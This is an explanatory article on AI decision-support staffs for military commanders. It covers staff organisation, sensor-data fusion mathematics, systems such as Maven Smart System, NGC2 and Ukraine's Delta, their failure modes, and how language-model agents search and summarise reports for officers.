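# AI Decision-Support Staffs for Military Commanders

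## What a command staff does and which tasks are given to AI

An AI staff is software that does part of the work of a military headquarters. It collects reports, keeps the map current, drafts plans and recommends actions to a human commander, who decides. Most newer systems consist of AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and memory so that they can pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents scan military data and present options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, write that several militaries are developing comparable systems or may soon do so. Armies had staffs long before they had computers, and the tasks given to the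 software still follow the way those staffs were organised.

### Command, control and the staff

Command and control (C2) is how a military makes operational decisions. It covers a commander's exercise of authority over forces and the people, procedures and systems involved. The official US definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, refers to "authority and direction by a properly designated commander". Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as the situation develops. For example, telling a brigade to hold a river until Thursday is command, and moving one of its companies two kilometres upstream because the water has dropped is control.

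A command staff consists of officers who collect information, make plans and write orders for a commander but do not command. Under the U.S. Army's 2019 manual *ADP 6-0*, commanders may delegate authority but remain solely responsible for what subordinates do with it.

Each staff section is named with a letter and a number. According to ARSOF History's *General Staff System*, the letter shows the type of headquarters: S for a brigade or below, G for a division or above, J for a joint headquarters of several services, and C for a multinational one. The number shows what the section does. Section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations, 4 logistics, and 6 communications. Section 5 once handled civil-military affairs, but in today's US Army it handles planning, and civil affairs has moved to section 9.

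Commanders have long left most of the writing to these officers. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British Fourteenth Army in Burma during the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name, but that he wrote only the intention himself, the paragraph that set out what he wanted to achieve. The U.S. Army reprints the remark in its manual and still expects commanders to prepare their own "commander's intent," a brief statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about.

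### One decision at a bridge

Suppose a brigade is defending a river with two bridges. Two of its battalions hold the bank, and a third waits in a wood behind them as the reserve, the force a commander keeps uncommitted until the enemy's main effort becomes clear. At 2:10 a.m., a drone crew reports a column of vehicles on the road to the north bridge.

The report goes to the intelligence section, the S-2. Ten minutes later a patrol hears engines in the same valley, and then an intercepted radio message suggests that the enemy is massing in the south. The S-2 officers have to work out whether the drone crew and the patrol have found one column or two, and how far to trust the intercept. Their conclusion goes onto the common operating picture, the shared, updated display of where friendly, enemy and civilian elements are and what they are doing. Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) quotes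 the stricter official American definition of the time, "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". Defense officials were already moving away from it, towards pictures that users assemble by pulling in what they need. One official told Nextgov that the aim was for everybody to understand what was happening, which did not require them all to look at the same view.

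Meanwhile the operations section, the S-3, drafts courses of action. A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for achieving a mission, stating who does what, where and when. The staff might offer three here:

- send the whole reserve north at once;
- send one company and hold back the rest;
- keep the reserve where it is and fly a second drone over the valley first.

The logistics officers check the fuel and whether the road will bear tanks, the personnel section reports the reserve's current strength, and the signallers check whether its radios will reach the north bridge. The commander then decides, for example, to send one company and accept the risk that one is too few. The S-3 writes this up as an order, which in the US Army has five standard paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The staff then watch what happens and start again if the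 column turns south.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop), and argued that the side that completes it faster gains an advantage. Orienting is the step in which experience and context shape how people interpret their observations. As Richard and colleagues point out, the loop describes a single decision-maker. It leaves out who may authorise what, how headquarters at different levels deal with one another, and how information moves between them, which take up much of a staff's day.

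When there is more time, a US Army staff works through the military decision-making process (MDMP). The cover of the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual of 1997, already shows its seven steps, the last under a shorter title:

1. Receipt of mission: the higher headquarters' order arrives and the staff warn subordinate units.
2. Mission analysis: the staff establish what the order requires, what limits it sets and what they do not know.
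3. COA development: they draw up candidate plans.
4. COA analysis: they play each plan through against the enemy's likely responses, which soldiers call wargaming.
5. COA comparison: they weigh the plans against common criteria.
6. COA approval: the commander picks one.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff write the order, send it out and hand it to those who will run the operation.

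At the bridge the staff did most of this in their heads, as staffs under pressure commonly do. The U.S. Army's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for staffs, notes that units short of planning time often omit steps, and that trainers had seen a significant loss of the ability to plan in detail. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a newer edition meant to reverse the same trend. Many staffs therefore already struggle to complete the process that AI is supposed to speed up.

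### Three generations of software

Headquarters have used databases and rule-based aids for decades. These store units' last reported positions, add up fuel, and apply rules that a programmer wrote, such as raising an alarm when an enemy symbol comes within ten kilometres of a bridge. Such a rule may be crude, but an officer can read it and predict what it will do.

Machine-learning detectors came next. Engineers show a detector many labelled images, and it learns from them to mark probable vehicles in new drone video, usually with a confidence score. The detector learns its own rule, which nobody can read, and its performance depends on how closely the terrain below the drone resembles the training images. These detections feed the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence, targeting and command data. They also matter to CJADC2, the wider US effort to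 connect the sensors and command systems of all services and allies.

The third generation is built on language models. A chatbot normally gives one answer to each question, while an agent built on the same model can search a database, read the result, check whether anything is missing and search elsewhere if so. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical naval task group whose agent maintains the common operating picture. The agent queries radars, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied networks, choosing the source it estimates will best fill the gaps, and it retains what it has gathered when the officers on watch change. It may also pass parts of a job to other agents with instructions in ordinary prose.

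All three generations can be at work on the bridge decision at once:

| Stage | What software can do | What is left to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive | Detectors mark vehicles in drone video; agents search and summarise messages | Judging how far to trust each source |
| The picture changes | Databases plot positions; other programs merge reports of the same column | Settling the conflict between drone and intercept |
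| Staff draft options | Planning aids work out march times; language models suggest COAs | Judging terrain, enemy and what is feasible |
| The commander chooses | Language models write summaries and comparisons | Choosing, and accepting the risk |
| Orders go out | Language models put a spoken plan into the standard format | Checking every name, line and time; signing |
| Staff check results | Databases track movement; agents flag departures from the plan | Deciding whether the plan still holds |

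Units vary widely in how much of this they use. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), in *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Later the lead planner talked through a defence at a map for twenty minutes while another tool transcribed the talk. Thirty minutes later, a language model had produced a first draft of the brigade order. The executive officer also had a tool write awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

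The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which left subordinate units the two-thirds of the available time that Army practice reserves for them. Lajeunesse and colleagues judge this much faster than most brigades manage, but they were assessing their own experiment and give no measured comparison. The planner, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action by hand rather than asking the software for them.

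Others have given AI more than the single tasks that the brigade at Fort Polk picked out. A military publication on DVIDS, the US armed forces' media service, reproduces instructions that cast the language model Claude as the staff of an Army corps, "operating as full G-2 and G-3 teams". Although the instructions were for a training exercise centred on intelligence, they gave the model the work of two whole staff sections. They direct the model to request certain facts before it builds anything, including the level of the headquarters and the commander's priority intelligence requirements, which are the questions the commander most needs answered.

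### Humans in the loop and on the loop

An automatic system with a "human in the loop" waits for someone to approve its next action, while one with a "human on the loop" acts by itself as someone watches and can interrupt. Some warships carry a defensive gun that operates with a human on the loop. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it fires at incoming missiles unless the operator stops it.

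An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. Software that identifies an enemy column near a bridge and proposes shelling it is decision support if an officer then gives the order. A munition that circles over a valley and dives on whatever its detector classifies as a tank is an autonomous weapon, even if the decision-support software uses the same detector.

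The distinction between being in the loop and on the loop is less clear in practice than on paper. An officer who must approve a proposal is in the loop whether they have fifteen seconds to decide or an hour and the raw video. The terms also describe single actions better than whole systems. In Richard and colleagues' planning scenario, agents revise their options as the situation changes, without being asked. A commander may therefore be in the loop for the decision to move the reserve, but at best on the loop for the searching and sorting that came before it.

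### Why armed forces want AI staffs, and what worries their critics

Much of the case for AI staffs rests on the growth of headquarters. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, an international relations scholar and Army reserve officer argues that staffs still follow a Napoleonic pattern and have grown so large to keep up with air, space and information operations that each added officer brings less benefit and more coordination work. Sensors now produce more data than analysts can read, and AI agents that sort it would let a smaller staff handle it.

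A large command post, the site where a commander and staff work, is also dangerous. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), an edition since replaced, a large post makes it easy to talk face to face but is easier for an enemy to find and hit. The scholar cites Russia's "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine as a warning of what precision artillery, missiles and drones do to headquarters that stay in one place. A satellite image in the American University article shows the electronic emissions of a brigade training in California, with the command posts as bright red patches. These dangers have led to proposals for smaller, dispersed staffs helped by AI agents.

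Russia and China have worked for several years on AI for command and control, according to Lajeunesse and colleagues. If their staffs adopt it faster, the gain in tempo seen at Fort Polk disappears, as Boyd's argument implies. The two countries also have strategies for disrupting American command systems, the Congressional Research Service notes, but the tools at Fort Polk ran in a connected, unclassified setting that nobody was attacking. A staff that relies on a distant commercial server may be slower than its opponent once the connection fails.

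The software does not always reduce the amount of reading. A Small Wars Journal account of one exercise reports that intelligence and executive summaries, which rarely passed three pages in earlier years, averaged 20 pages once a language model helped to write them. The account presents this as added depth, but a commander with ten minutes before a decision might find the summaries too long.

The central worry about AI staffs is that whoever selects and frames the information shapes the decision. Richard and colleagues describe this in terms of decision rights, or who gets to decide what. They argue that an agent that picks which sources to query has acquired some of those rights, because its choice determines what the commander has to reason with, and that this can happen without anyone in the organisation having decided on it. In the bridge example, suppose an agent gives the radio intercept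 a low score and leaves it out of the summary. The commander now sees two reports, both pointing north, and sends the entire reserve. The commander has full authority over this decision, but the omission has largely settled it. Dropping the third option, to wait and look again, would have a similar effect.

Human staffs also select and frame what a commander sees, and Slim's officers must have left out a great deal. Human and AI staffs differ partly in how well the commander knows them. Over months, a commander learns that one intelligence officer is cautious and another excitable, and can ask either of them what is missing. Their work also reads differently. The drafts at Fort Polk were fluent whether or not they were correct, and section chiefs found errors that included wrong unit designations, invented names for lines on the map, and march times off by thirty to sixty minutes. An hour's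 error in the reserve's march could lose the bridge. The scholar in the American University article, who favours AI staffs, concedes that untrained users tend to let a model replace their own critical thinking. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, sees a related danger in relying too heavily on what can be measured. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the real effect of these tools on human thinking and decision-making unexplored.

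Lajeunesse and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their exercise. The commander and staff used the hours saved on clerical work to think about the fight, and trained officers caught the mistakes. But those mistakes were in a text that officers could check against the division's order or by measuring on the map. If a summary omits an intercept, officers can find the omission only by going back to the original reports, which is the work the software was meant to save.

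## Combining sensor and command data into one picture

Somebody has to combine the reports about the river valley before anyone can summarise them. People in large American operations centres still do much of this work by hand. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, calls this the "swivel chair" approach in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Analysts read several displays and type what they find into another system, partly because the systems use different formats and hold data at different classification levels. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who helped found the American effort to automate this work, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. That is one advocate's rough estimate, but it explains the appeal of data fusion, software that combines reports from several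 sources into one estimate of what is there.

### From raw feeds to shared objects

At the river, four kinds of record arrive within half an hour. The drone sends video, with the aircraft's position and camera angle recorded in each frame. The patrol sends a text message with a map reference. A direction finder gives the bearing of an enemy radio, and the supply database has a row for every fuel truck. A small program called a connector reads each feed, converts its times to one clock and its coordinates to one system, and keeps the original next to the converted copy. Simple conversion mistakes can cause very large errors. If the patrol writes local time and the connector reads it as Greenwich time, the estimated position of a column driving at 30 km/h is off by 30 km for each hour of difference.

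The converted records still use different words for the same thing. The drone's software may label as "wheeled vehicle, 6" what the patrol called "about six trucks". An ontology, which is a shared data model, maps both to the same kind of object, a group of vehicles with a position, time, number, side and source. It also stores links between objects, such as that the vehicles are on a road, the road crosses the north bridge, and the bridge can carry forty tonnes. An officer who selects the vehicles can then find out whether they could cross.

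The people who write the ontology also decide which distinctions the combined data keeps. If they map one service's "tank" and another's "armoured vehicle" to a single type, nobody using that data can tell a tank from an armoured ambulance without checking the original record.

Video needs an extra step because someone or something must first find the objects in each frame. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites this as a reason to use detectors, which draw boxes around possible objects so that analysts only have to confirm or reject each one.

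The software then has to convert the box around a vehicle in the image into a location on the ground, using the aircraft's position, the camera's angle and the height of the terrain. At a range of 5 km, a one-degree error in the camera's angle shifts the vehicle's calculated location about 87 m to one side.

### One column or two

Next the software decides whether two reports concern the same object by comparing the distance between them with the distance that error alone could explain. Suppose the drone crew place the column 2,000 m from the north bridge, and at the same moment a ground radar places one at 1,850 m. The error in the drone crew's reports has a standard deviation of 100 m, so about two in three fall within 100 m of the truth. The radar's standard deviation is 50 m. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two reports has a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about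 112 m. The gap of 150 m is only 1.3 times that, so a single column could easily have produced both reports. Many systems reject a match when the gap reaches around three standard deviations.

The patrol's report is harder to match because it came ten minutes after the drone's. A column driving at 30 km/h covers 5 km in that time. If its speed is uncertain by 5 km/h, its projected position is uncertain by more than 800 m. The limit for a match then widens to about 2.5 km, so a report of a second column 2 km behind the first would also pass the test.

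Other evidence, such as the number of vehicles or their direction of travel, can help show whether reports describe one column or two. Some programs keep both possibilities open until later reports make one more likely. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects, so the programs have to drop the less likely ones, and sometimes they drop the right one.

If the software mistakes one enemy column for two, the commander may commit the whole reserve against a force half the size shown. If it merges two columns into one, the map shows only half the enemy, and the averaged position may be an empty stretch of road between the two columns.

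### Fusing the estimates and counting each report once

Once the software has matched the drone's report with the radar's, it combines their positions. The standard method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared, so that the more exact report counts for more:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the reported positions, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, and x and σ the fused position and its standard deviation. The inverse variance is 1/100² = 0.0001 for the drone and 1/50² = 0.0004 for the radar, so the radar gets four-fifths of the weight. The fused position is 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 1,850, or 1,880 m from the bridge. The two inverse variances add up to 0.0005, which gives a variance of 2,000 m² and a standard deviation of about 45 m. Adding the less precise drone report therefore improves slightly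 on the radar's 50 m.

The improvement is real only if the errors are independent. Suppose the radar's report arrives twice, once directly and once through the neighbouring brigade, whose staff forwarded it under a new number. The software treats the copies as two separate sightings, adds their inverse variances (0.0004 each), and shows a standard deviation of 35 m. The second copy adds no information about the column, so the true figure is still 50 m. Four copies would reduce the displayed figure to 25 m.

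When the same report is counted twice, the copies agree perfectly, so the symbol does not move and an officer sees only that the picture has become more certain. A band of two standard deviations on either side of the symbol should contain the column about 95 times in 100, but double counting makes the band too narrow, and it would contain the column only 84 times.

Sources can also be partly independent. Two drones that rely on the same faulty terrain map share some of their error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, combining two reports that each have a typical error of 50 m reduces the error to about 43 m, compared with 35 m if the errors were independent.

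The simplest guard against double counting is to label each report with a permanent identifier and a list of the sensors behind it, so that the software can discard repeats. Some military data links add a rule that only the unit with the best view of an aircraft or ship reports its track to the rest. Labels fail when somebody retypes a report, as analysts do in centres where they copy data by hand between systems, or when a language model summarises three reports and the summary enters the system as a fourth.

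Two headquarters that exchange finished estimates can avoid double-counting by subtracting the information they know they share. Suppose the brigade has fused the drone and radar reports, for a total of 0.0005, while its neighbour has only the radar report, at 0.0004. Adding the two totals counts the radar report twice and gives 0.0009, which implies an error of only 33 m. Subtracting the shared 0.0004 once gives the correct error of 45 m.

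Often nobody knows how much two estimates overlap. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, deals with that case. It replaces the sum in the formula with a weighted average:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

The software chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make the result as precise as possible, and weights the positions to match. If neither report's stated error is too small, the result's won't be either, however much the reports overlap. For the duplicated radar report, every choice of ω gives 50 m, which is correct. For the drone and the radar, the best choice puts all the weight on the radar and again gives 50 m, although the two reports were independent and could have been combined to give 45 m. When position is measured along a single line, the method just keeps the more precise report.

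Covariance intersection is more useful in two dimensions, where it works with covariance matrices, tables of how the error spreads in each direction. For example, one sensor might be accurate to 50 m east–west but only to 200 m north–south, and another might be the reverse. If the two are independent, ordinary fusion gives an error of about 49 m in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 69 m, but that figure doesn't understate the error even if the sensors share a source.

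### Friendly units, supplies and civilians

Friendly units report their own positions through trackers in vehicles and handheld devices. Logistics records show what those units can do. For example, a reserve battalion with fuel for ten kilometres can't reach a bridge fifteen kilometres away. At US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, planners used to gather operational and supply information separately and combine it in documents and slides. GAO reports that when the Pentagon joined two large data systems in one of its experiments, planners could immediately see supply problems with a course of action and change it.

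Civilians are harder to represent. An army can fit trackers to its own trucks, but for information about people sheltering in a village it depends on lists of protected sites, old population maps, notices from aid organisations and local reports. In October 2024 the Pentagon set out twelve functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. GAO's summary of them includes tracking targets, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies, but does not mention civilians.

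The last step is the display. A useful symbol shows what the object is, who reported it, when it was last seen and how far off the position may be. If the column's symbol stays at 1,880 m, an officer who looks at the map half an hour later may not realise that the vehicles could have crossed the bridge by then. Some displays fade old symbols or widen the circle around them. Officers also need to be able to open the original frame or message from the symbol, because they cannot tell from a fused position alone that the software merged two columns.

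### Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (MSS) lets users carry out most of these steps through one map. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined soon afterwards and is still the main contractor. "Maven" also covers other AI work, including the models that recognise targets, while MSS is the platform where people see those models' output alongside other data.

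CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. The number is a better measure of breadth than of reliability, because several feeds may carry images from the same satellite.

Palantir's own documentation lists six basic functions:

- managing the battlespace;
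- managing targets;
- planning and carrying out operations;
- detecting objects in imagery;
- preparing intelligence for release to allies;
- generative AI, which lets users question the data in ordinary language.

On the map, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. A user can select a detection, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections from one to the next. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported a later count from Stanley of "six, eight, ten". CSIS relied partly on Palantir's documents and demonstrations, which are good evidence of what the software can do but weaker evidence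 of how often its picture is right.

MSS has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimated about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. A news item linked in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) put the total above 100,000 in September 2026.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted that all combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, already used it. The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

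The memo also moved oversight of MSS to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By February 2026, that office's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In April, 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

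Since 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps has offered MSS accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered, on unclassified, secret and top secret networks. NATO's version reached initial operating capability earlier that year. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 member nations have access. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, can use it. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, told Forces News that generals and admirals support it but that many officers at David's rank would rather stick with PowerPoint.

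### CJADC2 without a framework

Feinberg's memo presents MSS as the centre of the Pentagon's strategy for CJADC2. The wider effort has been hard to define since it began in 2019. Its first slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter", which a senior Air Force official told GAO most people now regard as unrealistic and unhelpful. Later briefings described it as a warfighting function, and even as an art and science of decision-making. In February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*).

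Fourteen months later, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own data projects contributed to it. The services were building systems largely in isolation, and units that ran experiments rarely shared what they had learned. Overly strict classification kept useful data separate, but the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the problem, and CJADC2's leaders thought it was outside their responsibility. Some officials also feared that the Pentagon was becoming so dependent on one contractor's AI software that it could not switch without great cost.

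Common standards reduce the number of translations needed to connect systems. GAO expects full command and control of a contested battlespace to require links among hundreds of critical systems. If 200 systems each used a private format, they would form 19,900 pairs, and each pair might need its own translation. With a shared data model, each system would need only one translation, for a total of 200.

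GAO also recorded gains. Central Command said that with methods from the Pentagon's experiments, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This is the command's own figure, and it measures the number of targets, not whether they were identified correctly. GAO recommended building the framework, sharing lessons, and identifying and addressing the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted two of the three recommendations and part of the other. All three were still open in July 2026, according to GAO's tracking.

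### Next Generation Command and Control and Delta

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) starts at a lower level, with the network that divisions and corps carry into the field. It has four layers. Radios and satellite links form the transport layer, and servers and cloud services form the infrastructure layer. The data layer holds the shared information, and officers work in the application layer on top. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that nearly nine-tenths of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for fiscal year 2026 was for transport and infrastructure. About 4% was for the data layer, where much of the combining of reports takes place.

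Two divisions have tested competing versions of NGC2, one from a team led by the defence technology company Anduril and the other from Lockheed Martin's team. In June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer, with Anduril in charge and Palantir and a smaller firm, Raft, as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). After a large desert exercise in July, the Army declared NGC2 ready for more units. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division used it there, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

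Other evidence supports Ellis's caution. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that some hardware struggled in the heat. That corps is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers at first. In August GAO listed the common operating picture, one of the system's key features, as still in development. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it had no total cost estimate and no schedule of which units would receive the equipment each year. The department agreed with GAO's criticism and said it had since drawn up a schedule to 2032, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). Congress included a provision in the final defence policy bill for fiscal year 2026 to withhold half of the NGC2 money until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing and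 fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

Ukraine took a cheaper approach with Delta. The system began with Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who flew drones for the army after Russia's first invasion in 2014. The defence ministry later adopted Delta, which combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from soldiers. Users open it in a web browser on an ordinary laptop, tablet or phone. In February 2023 the government approved its wider use and allowed it to run on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles.

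The three systems therefore face different problems. Maven connects headquarters that already have good networks, but it has to combine data from many varied sources. NGC2 has to bring its own network, so soldiers must carry, power and cool its radios, antennas and servers. A new unit can start using Delta within an afternoon, but Delta relies on whatever internet connection the unit has. Ukrainian civilians can also report Russian troops through a government chatbot. This gives the army many more observers than it could get by buying sensors, though anyone who gets past the identity check can send a false report.

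### How the picture goes wrong

An outdated record can look the same as a current one. In May 1999 American aircraft in a NATO campaign bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American officials said that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that none of the databases they checked had the embassy at its new address. China rejected this explanation. If the American account is correct, checking more databases made the planners more confident without giving them new information, which is a form of double counting.

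Mistaken identity often begins when someone attaches a correct observation to the wrong object. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation concluded that an operator had probably linked the airliner's track to a transponder code from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. Modern fusion systems link observations to objects automatically and in far greater numbers.

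A map can look complete even when civilian data are missing. A building without a protected-site marker may be empty, or families may have moved in last week without anyone recording it. The display could shade areas with no recent civilian data if its developers built in that feature.

An enemy can also feed the system false data. In June 2021, the position signals that ships broadcast to avoid collisions showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both moored in Odesa. Comparing different kinds of sensors exposes many such tricks. For example, a wooden tank may look real in a photograph but appear cold in an infrared image. But a careful enemy can add a heater and a radio transmitter, so that the readings match and the software becomes more confident that the decoy is a real tank. The formula cannot correct for this because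 it treats errors as random scatter around the truth.

*美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an article on the Chinese military's news site 中国军网, claims that Maven's accuracy drops noticeably under heavy jamming, among city buildings and against camouflage. The article gives no figures, and a rival military published it. Still, these are weaknesses one would expect in detectors trained on clearer images.

Jamming also cuts the links between headquarters. In *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023), Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says commanders should assume that communications will fail in places. When a link fails, each headquarters continues with its own copy of the picture, and the copies diverge. An area whose sensor has stopped reporting can look empty. When the link returns, old reports arrive all at once, some for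 the second time, and the software has to sort them by when the object was seen rather than when the message arrived.

NGC2 puts servers close to the front so that units can keep working alone, but those servers are small. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, contrasted the foxhole with strategic headquarters, where storage and computing are almost unlimited. The Army has gradually made its tests more demanding. Its evaluators found the transport layer resilient in an early 2026 exercise, but GAO notes that the exercise did not stress it to full capacity. For the next large test, in May, The Washington Times (2026) reported plans for units to attack one another with electronic warfare and cyberattacks while soldiers ran the system largely by themselves. The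 U.S. Army said afterwards that the exercise had stressed every element, but its announcement gave no measure of how accurate the picture remained.

A combined picture is also more valuable to a spy than any of its parts. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were using a compromised defence ministry email account to send Delta's users fake requests to update their security certificates. The fake updates installed malware that stole files.

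NGC2 had a more basic weakness in its security. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported that any authorised user could reach all the data and that the system kept no log of what users did. Stone quotes the officer as writing, "We cannot control who sees what," and that the Army could not verify that the software itself was secure. An intruder with one stolen account might have read or altered the whole picture without the system recording it.

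Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated state of the programme, and the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review was part of finding and fixing such weaknesses. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 security teams were scanning new software continuously, and that every application had to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it entered the operational environment. These checks address the memo's complaint about unverified software more directly than its complaint about who can see what.

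## AI agents that search reports and brief the staff

Much of what a headquarters knows is in patrol messages, intercept summaries, supply returns and earlier assessments, and never appears on the map. A brigade can receive hundreds of these documents in a night. Language-model agents search them and write short answers for officers who have no time to read them all.

### How an agent answers a question

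At the river, the operations officer asks at 2:30 a.m. whether the enemy is massing in the south, as the intercepted radio message suggested. The agent that receives the question consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it. The program sends the model a text containing the question, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to search the patrol log for entries since midnight. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model answers or the program reaches a limit on time or steps.

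The standing instructions should include the commander's intent, because the question of whether the enemy is "massing" in the south is ambiguous on its own. The officer has to decide whether to release the reserve, so bridging equipment matters much more than a few scouts. Without the intent, the model has to guess what "massing" means, and the rest of the search depends on that guess.

Next the model breaks the question into parts: whether anyone has seen vehicles on the southern road, which unit sent the intercepted message, whether that unit has bridging equipment, and what the neighbouring brigade knows. It matches each part to a source its developers have connected, such as the intercept archive or the drone log.

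Many agents search by meaning as well as by keyword. A smaller model converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The program converts the query in the same way and returns the closest passages, perhaps the top ten. A search for tanks can therefore find a patrol's message about "heavy diesel noise". But closeness reflects a passage's subject, not its truth or importance. "No movement on the southern road" and "heavy movement on the southern road" may get very similar numbers, and an important passage ranked below the cutoff is not passed to the main model.

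The model calls a tool for exact calculations. For example, it writes the name of a route planner and the input values, and the planner returns a march time. If the model enters a truck's speed for a column of tanks, the planner will return a precise but wrong time.

On a larger job, a lead agent passes parts of the work to other agents. One reads the intercepts, another reads the drone log, and each returns a one-paragraph summary. This saves time, but the lead agent often works from the summaries without seeing the original records. If an agent reads forty intercepts and reports that "radio traffic has increased", the lead agent cannot tell whether the increase came from a single operator.

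The model retains nothing about the job beyond the text the program sends it, and that text has a maximum length, known as the context window. When the text for a job would exceed this limit, the program has the model condense the earlier material or write notes to a file. The agent also uses these notes to continue work from one shift to the next. An officer who comes on watch at 6 a.m. can ask what changed overnight, and the agent will answer partly from notes it wrote at 3 a.m.

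Finally, the model writes the briefing. Five lines might be enough for the operations officer: a judgement, the evidence for it, the evidence against it, the sources that did not respond, and the time of the newest record.

### What the search leaves out

If the brigade received 400 messages overnight, the agent might retrieve 60 and cite five, so the officer would read just over 1% of the night's messages. The tool is meant to reduce the officer's reading, but this also lets the agent's searches determine which messages the officer can consider.

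The wording of a query affects which reports an agent finds. A search for "enemy massing in the south" favours reports of massing, while a search for signs that the south is quiet would bring up others. An agent may also stop searching once it finds three reports that agree. Its developers can require it to search for evidence against its first answer, though this takes longer.

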